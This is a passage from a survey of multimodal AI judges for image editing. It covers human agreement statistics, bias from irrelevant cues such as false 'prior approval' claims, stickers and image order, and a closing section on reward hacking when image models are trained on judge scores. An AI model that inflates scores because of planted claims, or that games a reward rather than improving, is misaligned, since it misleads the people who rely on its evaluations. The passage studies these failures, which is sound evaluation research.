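The automatic judge's agreement with people on consistency (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.524) was fairly close to people's agreement with each other (0.592). The headline figure of 74.7 percent accuracy in matching the overall human result is less impressive. If it refers to whether an edit succeeded on all three questions, a judge that marked every edit as a failure would be right about 83 percent of the time, because so few edits succeeded.

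### Which changes each method misses

No test covers all four kinds of change in the table below, so some entries are inferences from how the methods work.

| Unwanted change | Pixels or LPIPS outside the edit | DINO, object by object | General judge | PVC-Judge or a judge with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity drift | Misses it if the person is in the edited region | May miss fine details of a face | Small models often miss lost skin texture | Training did not help PVC-Judge with portraits |
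| Small object change | Detects it, but the score hardly moves | Misses objects that aren't on the list, and averages hide the rest | Can mistake the images for identical | Tools can reveal it if they list the object |
| Global colour shift | Detects it, but can't tell whether the user wanted it | Probably misses a mild one | Strong models usually notice, small ones often don't | Pixel tools can detect it, but the judge must decide whether it was wanted |
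| Cropping | Penalises even a slight crop heavily | Misses it if the objects are still recognisable | Unknown | Unknown |

Identity drift is especially hard to measure when the instruction concerns the person. If the user asks for a red coat, BPM may exclude the whole person from the comparison, so the face could change without affecting the preservation score. Using a face-recognition model to compare the faces separately, as was done to build PVC-Judge's training data, avoids this problem. This separate check matters most for small faces in the background, where *GEditBench v2* found that even leading commercial editors had trouble preserving identity.

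Some editors are known to shift the colours of the whole image. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's image generator tends towards yellow, orange and warm lighting, and Chen and colleagues found that brightness drifts over repeated edits. A slightly warmer tint may be acceptable in a holiday photograph, but it would be a problem in a paint shop's product photographs.

Cropping has had the least attention. If an editor trims a narrow strip from one side and enlarges the rest to fit, almost every pixel moves, and the L2 score can fall as far as it would for a much worse edit. The same image could get a nearly perfect DINO score, because the detector would find each object in its new position. Aligning the two images before comparing them would let a program report the missing strip separately from any changes to the rest.

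## How closely rubric scores follow human judgements

Papers often give one figure for how well a judge agrees with people, but that figure can measure either whether the judge applies the rubric as a person would or whether its scores predict which image people prefer. Suppose a rubric gives most of its points for correct spelling, and a judge marks down a beautiful poster because it says "OPNE" instead of "OPEN". A person using the same rubric would mark it down too, so the judge has applied the rubric correctly. But if most people would still choose that poster over a dull one with the right spelling, the score is a poor predictor of their preferences.

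The question a study answers depends on what its human raters did. For *MoI-Bench*, a benchmark for image models that could run on a phone, Feng, Rao and colleagues (2026) had two annotators answer the same questions as the judge, using the same conditions for each score. They note that the results concern rubric scores rather than users' preferences. For *PixelBench*, which tests how well language models draw pixel art, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had ten people with art backgrounds rank twelve artworks per task. These raters considered both visual quality and the prompt but decided for themselves how to balance the two, so their rankings are closer to preferences.

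People's consistency ratings and overall preferences can differ even for the same images. Agrawal and colleagues' raters found GPT Image 1.5 far less consistent than Seedream but slightly preferred its edits, so a judge that reproduced the consistency ratings perfectly would have wrongly predicted that they preferred Seedream.

### How far people agree with each other

People agree about some qualities of an image much more than others. Ventura, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Editor's Choice*, measured this while testing Entity-Rubrics, a method for scoring edits with open-ended instructions. For example, a user might ask an editor to make a dog look as if it has just come back from a long, rainy trip. The editor could wet the fur, add mud or put the dog in a bathtub, so a checklist of required changes would be unfair. Entity-Rubrics instead checks whether the changes that the editor chose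 fit the instruction:

1. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, receives the source image and the instruction, but not the result. It lists the objects, background elements such as grass, and overall properties such as lighting. It labels each one as something that should change, may change or should stay the same.
2. The judge then sees the edited image and adds anything new to the list. For each entry, it describes what changed and decides whether the change, or the lack of one, helps or harms the edit.
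3. It checks for missing changes, excessive editing and a scene that no longer makes sense, then gives a final score from 1 to 10.

No formula turns the entries into the final score, so the judge still has to decide how much each one matters.

In the human study, three raters assessed each of 360 edits, which came from six editors and 60 instructions. The table shows how well the raters agreed, measured by a version of Fleiss' kappa that squares the differences between ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 1 and 2.

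| What people rated | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Preservation of everything that should stay the same | 0.61 |
| Instruction following | 0.54 |
| Whether each listed object or property was right | 0.41 |
| Image quality | 0.28 |

Raters agreed most about preservation, probably because they could compare the result with the source, whereas they had no reference for image quality. Kappa was lower for individual objects than for the instruction as a whole, so breaking the edit into smaller parts didn't improve agreement. With an open-ended instruction, two people can agree that a dog looks rain-soaked but disagree about whether the sofa should be wet too.

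This order doesn't hold in the tests for *VIEScore*, where people agreed more about the quality of edits than about their semantic consistency (SC). Those edits came from older models that often produced obvious damage, which may have made quality easier to rate. Kappa and correlation tend to fall when the images are similar in quality, even if the raters are just as careful.

The judge's Entity-Rubrics scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of instruction following, compared with 0.54 for *VIEScore*'s method and 0.41 for a measure based on CLIP. Ventura and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash for both rubric methods, so the gain over *VIEScore* comes from the procedure, not a stronger model.

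### Why a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

A judge can correlate more strongly with a human rater than two raters correlate with each other. Both raters' errors lower the correlation between them, but only the rater's errors lower a perfect judge's correlation with that rater. Averaging several raters' scores cancels some of those errors.

The usual model treats each rating as the image's true score plus a random error. It assumes that the errors are independent and that all raters are equally accurate. If any two raters correlate at r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

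R = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability (R) is the share of the variation in the average human rating that comes from real differences between the images. A perfect judge would correlate with that average at √R.

If three raters' scores correlate with each other at 0.45, the reliability of their average, R, is 1.35/1.90 ≈ 0.71, so a perfect judge would correlate with that average at √0.71 ≈ 0.84. A fourth rater as accurate as the others would correlate with it at √0.45 × √0.71 ≈ 0.57. A judge that reaches 0.45 against the average therefore does worse than another person would, even though 0.45 is also the correlation between two individual raters.

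Claims of "human-level" scoring often overlook whether the scores were compared with one person's ratings or with an average of several people's. In *VIEScore*, GPT-4o's overall correlation with human ratings was 0.404, which looks close to the 0.45 between people. If those human ratings were averages of three raters, the fairer comparison is with 0.57, the correlation expected between one person and such an average, and the gap is more than three times as large.

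To compare the judge, GPT-6 Astra, fairly with a human rater, Hong and colleagues left out one of their ten raters at a time and checked how well that rater and the judge each agreed with the average ranking from the other nine. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, adjusted for ties.

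| Comparison | Average Kendall's tau per task |
|---|---|
| One rater with another | 0.459 |
| One rater with the average of the other nine | 0.578 |
| Judge with the average of the same nine | 0.554 |

The judge appears to be better than people when compared with the first figure, but it is slightly below the average rater when compared with the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Individual raters ranged from 0.465 to 0.649, and the judge did better than three of the ten.

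In *MoI-Bench*, both judges' scores correlated strongly with human scores but were clearly less accurate than a person's. GPT-4o's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.779 with the average of the two annotators, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's reached 0.852. The annotators correlated with each other at 0.904. A third annotator who agreed with each of them that closely would have a correlation of about 0.93 with their average.

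The assumptions are only approximately true. If every rater overlooks a window that has moved, the raters will agree, and a judge that detects the change will seem less accurate. Differences in taste aren't random errors either. If some people like saturated colours and others don't, averaging more ratings won't reveal a true score.

### When people and the judge use the same rubric

*MoI-Bench* has unusually specific criteria. In one example, the instruction is to remove the leftmost person from a group photograph. The judge answers 14 questions, such as whether the person is completely gone, whether the new background has a visible seam, and whether everyone else still looks like the same person. Each answer is scored 0, 0.6 or 1, and each question describes what each score requires. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions without access to any results, and people then checked them.

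*ImageEdit-R1* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler rubric to test a system that divides complicated requests into steps before editing. The rubric gives up to four points for fulfilling the request, three for image quality and three for preserving everything else. Three people scored 100 edits using the same written criteria as the judges.

| | Fulfilment (0–4) | Quality (0–3) | Preservation (0–3) | Total (0–10) |
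|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average from people | 2.84 | 2.38 | 2.73 | 7.95 |
| Average from judges | 3.43 | 2.41 | 2.26 | 8.10 |
| Correlation | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.59 | – |

The two totals are very close only because two differences nearly cancel out. The judges gave edits higher scores than people did for fulfilling the request and lower scores for preserving the rest of the image. The average quality scores were almost identical, but quality had the lowest correlation, so the judges often disagreed with people about individual images.

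Disagreement among the human raters may explain part of the low correlation for quality. Zhao and colleagues don't report how well their raters agreed, but the kappas from Ventura and colleagues allow a rough check. If the two groups of raters were equally consistent, a perfect judge would reach a correlation of about 0.88 for fulfilment, 0.73 for quality and 0.91 for preservation. The actual judges reached 75, 59 and 65 percent of those limits, so they would still do worst on quality after allowing for rater noise.

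*GRADE* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested edits that require academic knowledge, such as drawing the product of a chemical reaction. For the main score, the judge answers weighted yes/no questions about the result and can compare it with a correct image. Separate scores cover consistency with the source and whether the diagram is clear and readable. Five experts scored results from three image models on 68 tasks.

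The study reports the average size of the judge's error, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of a correlation.

| Judge | Reasoning | Consistency | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.119 | 0.095 | 0.084 |
| GPT-5 | 0.152 | 0.168 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.180 | 0.123 | 0.084 |

In *GRADE*, Gemini 3 Flash scored readability more accurately than it would have by giving every diagram the same score, which can be enough to keep the average error small. Readability for the same three image models averaged about 0.8 on the full benchmark, so giving every diagram full marks would produce an average error of about 0.2, more than twice Gemini's. But part of Gemini's advantage could come from recognising the weakest model's diagrams, which were much less readable than the others'.

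Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoVis*, asked experts to rank presentation slides instead of scoring them. Two groups of two experts agreed on an order for five slides, separately for each dimension. GPT-4.1, the judge, put 88.7 percent of 2,153 pairs of slides in the same order as the experts.

The table summarizes these studies and adds the human comparisons from *Complex-Edit*. When a study covers several dimensions, the table lists the results in the same order as the dimensions.

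| Study | Sample | Human raters | Judge | What people assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | 800 pairs of edits | At least 2 per pair | GPT-4o | Instruction, preservation, quality | Correlation of 0.446, 0.451, 0.234 |
| Ventura and colleagues, 2026 | 360 edits | 3 per edit | Gemini 3 Flash | Instruction | Spearman 0.66 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | 100 edits | 3 | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fulfilment, quality, preservation | Correlation of 0.66, 0.43, 0.59 |
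| Feng and colleagues, 2026 | About 7,750 images from 19 models | 2 | GPT-4o; Gemini 3.1 Pro | Combined rubric score | Spearman 0.779; 0.852 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 68 tasks, 3 models | 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Reasoning, consistency, readability | Average error of 0.119, 0.095, 0.084 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 2,153 pairs of slides | 2 groups of 2 | GPT-4.1 | Each dimension separately | Kendall 0.640, Spearman 0.700 |
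| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 1,200 artworks | 10 | GPT-6 Astra | Overall ranking | Kendall 0.557 |

### One artwork or a whole leaderboard

Hong and colleagues measured both instance-level and system-level agreement. Twelve language models each produced artworks for 100 tasks, giving 1,200 in total. The judge scored each artwork separately from 0 to 100. Within a task, its ranking had an average Kendall's tau of 0.557 with the ranking from all ten raters. Ignoring ties, the judge put about 78 percent of pairs in the same order as the raters.

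The ranking of the 12 models was much more accurate, with a Spearman correlation of 0.958 between the judge and people. Rankings from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.980, so the judge ranked the models nearly as well as another group of people would. No model's position differed by more than two places between the judge's ranking and the human one. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the models tested, and the judge ranked it first, but so did nine of the ten raters.

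The results for Entity-Rubrics are similar. The correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings was 0.66 for individual edits, but the judge and people ranked the six editors in the same order except for the top two, whose average human ratings differed by only 0.01.

A judge that is better on individual images doesn't necessarily produce a better leaderboard. Hong and colleagues tried two other judges with the same instructions.

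| Judge | Kendall's tau within a task | Spearman correlation for the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.557 | 0.958 |
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | about 0.50 | 0.825 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about 0.41 | 0.958 |

DeepSeek was the least accurate within tasks, but its leaderboard was as close to the human one as GPT-6 Astra's was. This may be because its errors were spread more evenly across the models. A few changes in rank can also have a large effect on the correlation, because there are only 12 models and several are close together.

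### How much the rubric text added

Hong and colleagues built up the judge's instructions in stages, so readers can see how much the rubric contributed. The first version asked only for an overall score. The second added a transparent margin to the artwork, to change how its large square pixels lined up with the patches in which a vision model processes an image. The third added a rubric for each type of task, and the rubric for characters mentioned pose, silhouette and anatomy. The last added a reference image for the same task.

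| Instructions | All 100 tasks | 75 generation tasks | 25 editing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| Margin added | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.536 |
| Rubric added | 0.544 | 0.553 | 0.517 |
| Reference image added | 0.557 | 0.563 | 0.538 |

The rubric raised Kendall's tau by 0.012, from 0.532 to 0.544. It raised agreement on new artworks but lowered it on edits, although 25 tasks are too few to be sure of a difference this small. Changing the judge had a much larger effect: replacing GPT-6 Astra with DeepSeek lowered agreement by 0.144.

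This is weak evidence against rubrics in general. The raters ranked the artworks by their own overall judgement, so a judge that followed the rubric more closely wouldn't necessarily agree with them more. GPT-6 Astra may also have applied criteria such as a clear character silhouette without the rubric. In the test of Entity-Rubrics, where people rated one specific quality, the more detailed procedure beat *VIEScore*'s by 0.12 with the same judge. The two gains use different statistics and aren't directly comparable, but a rubric probably helps more when people are also answering a specific question.

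### Why the results differ so much

The results range from 0.234 to 0.852 partly because some criteria are more concrete than others. "Is the leftmost person completely removed?" is hard to interpret in different ways, while "good quality with minor artifacts" depends on what a rater considers minor. Quality had the lowest correlation in both studies in the table that reported it separately, and Ventura and colleagues' raters also agreed with each other least about it.

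Images that differ greatly are also easier to agree about, as the results for different kinds of pixel art show.

| Type of task | Agreement between raters | Agreement between judge and raters |
|---|---|---|
| Canvases above 64 pixels | 0.504 | 0.697 |
| Characters | 0.492 | 0.609 |
| Canvases of 16 pixels or less | 0.343 | 0.472 |
| Materials, such as a repeating tile | 0.263 | 0.460 |

A large canvas gives a strong model room to add depth and detail, so the artworks differ more. On the smallest canvases, the judge's scores were closer together and people also found it harder to choose a winner.

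Mixing strong and weak image models can have the same effect. Feng and colleagues included both GPT Image 2 and models small enough for a phone. A judge can then get a fairly high correlation by recognising which images came from a poor model, even if it can't rank images from the same model. *VIEScore* averages correlations calculated separately for each image model, so differences between models don't raise its figures. This could account for much of the difference between its correlation of 0.404 and the 0.779 in *MoI-Bench*, both with GPT-4o as the judge.

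The way ties are handled can make the same judge look better or worse. GPT-4.1 put 88.7 percent of "valid" pairs of slides in the right order, and its average Kendall's tau was 0.640. If the percentage had covered all pairs, with no ties, tau would have been about 0.77. Tied slides probably explain some of the difference, and averaging tau over many short rankings, instead of pooling all the pairs, could explain the rest.

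Small samples add uncertainty that papers often leave out. With 100 edits, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.58, and a correlation of 0.59 has one of about 0.45 to 0.70. Because these intervals overlap, the judges in *ImageEdit-R1* may be no worse at scoring quality than at scoring preservation.

Kendall's tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation for the same rankings, as it was for the slides (0.640 against 0.700). The difference between 0.557 for pixel art and 0.66 for open-ended edits therefore doesn't show that Gemini 3 Flash is a better judge than GPT-6 Astra. To compare them, researchers would have to run both judges on the same images and compare their scores with those of the same human raters.

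## Whether irrelevant cues move the scores

A judge that agrees with people on a benchmark may still respond to features irrelevant to an image's merit. For example, if none of the benchmark's images has a black border, the agreement figure can't show how the judge would score an image with one.

People may share the judge's bias. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. Of the two real faces, people tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked about image fidelity and quality. The effect was larger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference. Some of the effect could reflect real differences in quality, because Mannering and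 colleagues assumed that the real photographs were equally good.

They also varied 40 facial attributes one at a time. For four of five reward models trained on human preferences, attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score. This bias may make a reward model agree with people more often.

A more direct test is to change something irrelevant, leave the image's merit alone and see whether the score moves.

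### Thirteen cues added to finished edits

EditJudgeBias, the benchmark in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, applies this test to 1,196 real edits from five public benchmarks. The researchers added 13 cues, one at a time:

- Two cues change only the judge's instructions. One claims that earlier reviewers rated the edit very highly, and the other names the model that produced it.
- Six change the look or frame of the whole image: higher saturation, higher brightness, a warm filter, a black border, a watermark, and a strip showing a word from the instruction.
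- Four depend on where the edit is: a red box around it, a magnified copy of it in a corner, a caption repeating the instruction, and an unrelated sticker elsewhere in the image.
- One swaps the order of two edits that the judge is comparing.

The judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus, and GPT-4o with the *VIEScore* rubric. Each gave separate ratings from 1 to 10 for instruction adherence, editing quality and detail preservation (source consistency).

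A changed rating is evidence of bias only if the cue left the edit's quality intact, so the researchers checked the ten cues that alter the image. Three multimodal models checked 110 images per cue for changes in quality. The researchers also tested what these models could detect by showing them deliberately damaged edits. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected roughly nine in ten edits that had been completely undone. GPT-4o-mini was good at detecting blur but caught only about 3 percent of the undone edits, so its approval is weak evidence that an edit still follows the instruction. People then checked 30 images per cue. Only the magnified copy looked doubtful, and the researchers left it out of their totals.

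Judges also change their ratings for no apparent reason. To measure this noise, the researchers re-saved images as high-quality JPEGs, which makes no visible difference, and separately had each judge rate 200 untouched edits again. Re-saving changed Gemini's rating for instruction adherence by about 1.75 points on average, compared with 0.27 points for Kimi. An average change of one point after adding a cue would therefore be strong evidence of an effect on Kimi but no evidence of one on Gemini.

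Noise moves ratings both up and down, so the researchers also calculated the average signed shift, which shows whether a cue pushes ratings in one direction. The table gives the lowest and highest average shift among the five judges.

| Cue | Instruction adherence | Editing quality | Detail preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of approval | +0.24 to +0.45 | +0.41 to +0.62 | +0.21 to +0.69 |
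| Model name | −0.10 to +0.13 | −0.13 to +0.18 | −0.12 to +0.46 |
| Higher saturation | −0.09 to +0.10 | −0.17 to +0.02 | −0.08 to +0.03 |
| Black border | −0.26 to +0.05 | −0.45 to +0.02 | −1.06 to −0.40 |
| Strip with a word | −0.67 to −0.17 | −1.07 to −0.55 | −0.92 to −0.21 |
| Red box | −0.39 to +0.03 | −1.17 to −0.25 | −0.86 to −0.11 |
| Sticker | −1.04 to −0.63 | −1.41 to −0.82 | −1.71 to −0.45 |

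The false claim raised all three ratings from every judge. This is the clearest evidence of bias, because the image did not change. Higher saturation never shifted the ratings by more than the noise.

The sticker covered at most 4 percent of the frame, yet it changed every judge's ratings more than any of the six whole-image cues did, on every type of rating. It is less convincing as evidence of bias, because a sticker nobody asked for is an unrequested change, and a good judge should lower the source consistency score for it. The people checking quality were told to consider only whether the requested edit had survived. The researchers acknowledge this problem. The drop in instruction adherence is harder to justify, since a sticker in the corner doesn't affect whether a car was made blue as requested.

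### What the cues did to agreement and rankings

The cues also changed how well the judges' ratings correlated with people's, and 33 of the 34 statistically significant changes were decreases. A cue that lowered every edit's score by the same number of points would have left the Spearman correlation unchanged, so the cues must have affected some edits more than others.

When the judges compared two edits, the false claim became "90% of human evaluators preferred Image A", or B. Agreement with people fell by 19 to 29 percentage points, depending on the judge, when the claim favoured the edit people had rejected, and rose by 4 to 26 points when it favoured the edit they had chosen. A researcher looking only at agreement might mistake that rise for better judging.

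Such shifts can change a leaderboard. In a set of 17 editing models, the researchers added the strip of text to one model's images at a time, which changed the top-ranked model under all five judges. In a second set, of eight models, none of the cues they tried changed the winner.

The judges' ranking differed across the three measures in the table. The first is the average size of the change in a rating when the researchers added a cue. The second is the average size of the change in correlation with human judgments, and the third is how often a judge kept the same preference after a swap.

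| Judge | Change in rating | Change in correlation | Same preference after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.53 (1st) | 0.027 (1st) | 80% (3rd) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.71 (2nd) | 0.035 (2nd) | 35% (5th) |
| GPT-4o, *VIEScore* rubric | 0.73 (3rd) | 0.062 (5th) | 69% (4th) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 (4th) | 0.047 (4th) | 85% (2nd) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.29 (5th) | 0.040 (3rd) | 90% (1st) |

Gemini ranks last on the first measure, but it may be a noisy judge rather than an easily influenced one, because its average change of 1.29 points is smaller than the change from re-saving an image. The differences in the last column are large, though, and a developer who chose Qwen for its steady ratings would get a very poor judge of pairs.

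### Cues in generated images

In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) made eight kinds of change to 500 images from DALL-E 3 and had eight judges score how well each image matched its prompt. Writing the whole prompt across the image had the most consistent effect. For indoor scenes, it raised GPT-4o's average score from 1.14 to 1.64 and that of LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older open model, from 1.11 to 2.30. Drawing boxes around the objects raised GPT-4o's average to 2.05 but hardly affected GPT-4.1-mini's. A beauty filter on faces raised the scores of four judges and lowered those of the other four.

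The smaller effects are uncertain. Hwang and colleagues count a change as successful if the average score rises at all, which would happen about half the time by chance. GPT-4o's scores rose in 68 percent of cases and GPT-4o-mini's in 65 percent. Hwang and colleagues also didn't check that their changes left image quality intact, and a brighter image might make a dim object easier to see. But writing "two hot air balloons" across a picture can't add a missing balloon, so the result for prompts written on images is still good evidence of bias.

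In EditJudgeBias, text and boxes added to edited images mostly lowered their scores, possibly because a judge that also sees the source image treats them as damage. However, a caption repeating the instruction raised GPT-4o's rating for instruction adherence by 0.39 points.

A judge may also prefer an image because its subject is typical. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested this with pairs of images for the same prompt. One prompt called for an animal by a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image showed a cockroach and one branch, while the other showed a cat, a more typical animal, but the branch was wrong.

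People chose the correct image in 82 to 91 percent of pairs, depending on the subject. GPT-5 scored the correct image higher in 51 to 56 percent of pairs, and CLIPScore did so in only 25 to 32 percent. Roy and colleagues checked image quality with two automatic measures, and each gave the correct and incorrect images almost the same average score.

CLIPScore's result is good evidence that it scores typical images higher, because a scorer that ignored the branch would be right about half the time. GPT-5's result is harder to interpret. GPT-5 may have missed the incorrect detail, as judges often miss defects, and Roy and colleagues count a tie as an error.

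They also trained a scorer, ProtoScore, which picked the correct image in 91 to 98 percent of pairs. But the correct image had the less typical subject in every training pair, so the scorer may partly have learned to give unusual subjects higher scores. Its agreement with people's choices was low, with a kappa of about 0.2.

*Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that score how well a caption fits an image. Harmless changes, such as mirroring the image or rephrasing the caption, shifted scores by about 6 to 9 percent on average. When two systems were only 0.7 percent apart, such changes reversed their order in up to about 37 percent of cases. People generally judged the changed image-caption pairs to be just as correct as the originals, so the shifts are probably errors.

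The perceived race of the person pictured can also affect the score. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared closely matched images of people who differed mainly in perceived race or gender. The reward models HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". The matched images also differed in small ways, such as earrings or background, but such random differences are unlikely to favour the same group across several datasets.

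### Stable because it isn't looking

A judge that ignored the image would pass any test that only checks whether irrelevant visual cues move its score. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, therefore measured both stability and sensitivity. They tested 26 multimodal models as judges of written answers to questions about images. Four of the nine changes they made to the judges' inputs were meant to be irrelevant, such as slightly altering the image, and should not have changed the score. The other five removed or mismatched something the judge needed, and should have lowered the score.

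Sensitivity here is the share of the possible drop in score that occurs. If an answer gets 9 out of 10 with its image and 7 when a black image replaces it, the sensitivity is (9 − 7)/(9 − 1) = 0.25. With black images, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.91 and GPT-5.1 only 0.19. LLaVA-Critic-72B, a model trained specifically as a judge, had the highest stability when the image was slightly altered (0.93 out of 1), but its sensitivity to a black image was just 0.15, so its scores hardly changed in either case.

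Judges that score images rather than answers may do better, since they must assess the image itself. The same risk still applies, so a test of irrelevant cues is much more informative when paired with a test that uses real defects.

### Which image comes first

In EditJudgeBias, swapping the order of two edited images reversed 60.9 percent of Qwen3.5-Plus's choices, while repeating the comparison in the same order reversed only 10.5 percent. For another judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 45.5 percent and 1.2 percent.

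Other studies of edits found the same kind of bias. Wu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was right in 55.3 percent of pairs when the better image was on the left and 50.2 percent when it was on the right. In *MEdit-Bench* (2026), which covers video editing, judges tended to favour whichever video came first. Their answers were very consistent across repeated runs in the same order, so repeating a question can make a biased judge look reliable.

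Scoring one item at a time can still produce order effects, because the rubric lists its scores in an order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, shuffled the five score descriptions in rubrics for text. Each score appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the last position about 20 percent of the time. On the two datasets with human ratings, Gemma-3-27B chose it 29 and 31 percent of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position. Depending on the judge and dataset, changing the order changed which answer ranked first for 15 to 41 percent of prompts. None of these studies includes the same test for image rubrics.

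### What the remedies cost

The usual remedy for order effects is to ask the judge in both orders and accept a winner only if the two answers agree. The table shows the results in EditJudgeBias for pairs in which people had a clear preference. "Decided" is the share of pairs for which the judge named a winner, and "correct" is the share of those decisions that matched people's preferences.

| Judge | One order: decided | One order: correct | Both orders: decided | Both orders: correct |
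|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | 88.5% | 76.7% | 91.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7% | 87.8% | 79.4% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o, *VIEScore* rubric | 94.3% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.1% | 49.9% | 31.1% | 36.7% |

The rule raises accuracy for four judges but also discards many correct answers. For every 100 pairs, GPT-5.5 loses about six correct decisions and five or six wrong ones. This is acceptable when choosing clean training pairs, since a developer can discard some, but less useful when every pair needs an answer. The rule also doubles the cost, and Qwen was still wrong about most of the pairs that remained.

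Wu and colleagues recommend showing each pair once in random order, which requires no extra comparisons. This keeps image order from systematically favoring one image model, though each choice may still depend on which image came first.

Repeated scoring reduces random noise, but it reduces order bias only if the order changes between runs. Xu and colleagues compared ten runs in varied orders with ten in a fixed order. Varying the order clearly improved agreement with people in eight of 12 comparisons, mostly for strongly biased judges. Three random orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from ten.

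Hiding the image model's name from the judge is easy and worth doing, but it may not stop a judge from favouring its own work. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that all the judges tested tended to favour their own captions, and that Qwen models mostly favoured each other's. Using a judge from a different model family is therefore a sensible precaution for images too, although a preference for familiar wording may not carry over to pictures.

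Using several judges helps when their biases point in different directions, but not when they all share a bias. In EditJudgeBias, the median of five judges' standardised scores hardly moved when the researchers named the image model, because some judges raised their scores and others lowered them. But the false claim raised the median by 0.16 standard deviations and the sticker lowered it by 0.45, because all five judges shifted in the same direction each time.

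Telling the judge to ignore superficial changes did little. When Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini this instruction, the average gain from a black border fell only from 10.4 to 10.1 percent. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the gain to 7.4 percent. They also had it make each comparison in both orders, and the altered images still gained votes, so correcting for order bias this way doesn't remove visual bias.

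Mannering and colleagues instead correct the score afterwards. They estimate how attractive each face is, then adjust the score to remove most of its dependence on that estimate. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. They fitted the correction to 1,000 images from each image model. The method requires knowing the irrelevant cue in advance and being able to measure it. If a model's more attractive faces also have fewer defects, the correction will remove some of the difference in score that is due to the defects.

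## What happens when image models are trained on the scores

Developers can use a score to improve an image model as well as to rank it. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several images for each prompt, a judge or reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score serves as the reward. Over thousands of rounds, the images tend to shift toward whatever the score overrates. If a judge slightly overrates bright colours, for example, the images get brighter and brighter. Raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

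A common version compares each image only with others made from the same prompt. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four images meet 9, 8, 8 and 7 of ten criteria, their adjusted scores are +1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. Training then makes the model more likely to produce images like the first and less likely to produce images like the last.

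The results would be the same if the images met 3, 2, 2 and 1 criteria, so a judge that is equally lenient towards every image does no harm here. But if the judge gives all four images the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Bright colours and extra limbs

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small image model, Janus-Pro-1B, with several rewards. Training with the preference model HPS led to vivid, over-saturated images. Training with an object detector led to simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle, as did training with a model that had learned to judge prompt alignment. Training with each reward raised that reward's score, while some other measures fell.

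Training with each reward also produced artefacts, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had an artefact. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, barely more than the 101 expected from guessing. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, so its scores did little to discourage artefacts.

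Combining HPS with the detector helped only partly, since neither reliably penalised these defects. A third reward, from a general model whose instructions were tuned to detect artefacts, scored the clean image higher in 161 pairs. Adding it to HPS raised realism on WISE, a separate benchmark, from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. All the trained models, including those trained without this third reward, beat the original on WISE for consistency, realism and aesthetics, so reward hacking can occur even in a model that has improved overall.

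Ban and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their work on Arena-T2I Hard. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the preference model HPSv3 alone raised its HPSv3 score by 33 percent but lowered its checklist score by about 14 percent. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 8 percent without improving the preference scores.

They then trained another model, FLUX.1-dev, on a checklist and the preference model PickScore together. Before adding the two scores, they converted each to standard deviations from its own average so that the one that varied more wouldn't dominate. The checklist score rose by 10.5 percent, compared with 6.8 percent after training on the checklist alone, and PickScore rose by 3.5 percent.

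### Rewards built from written criteria

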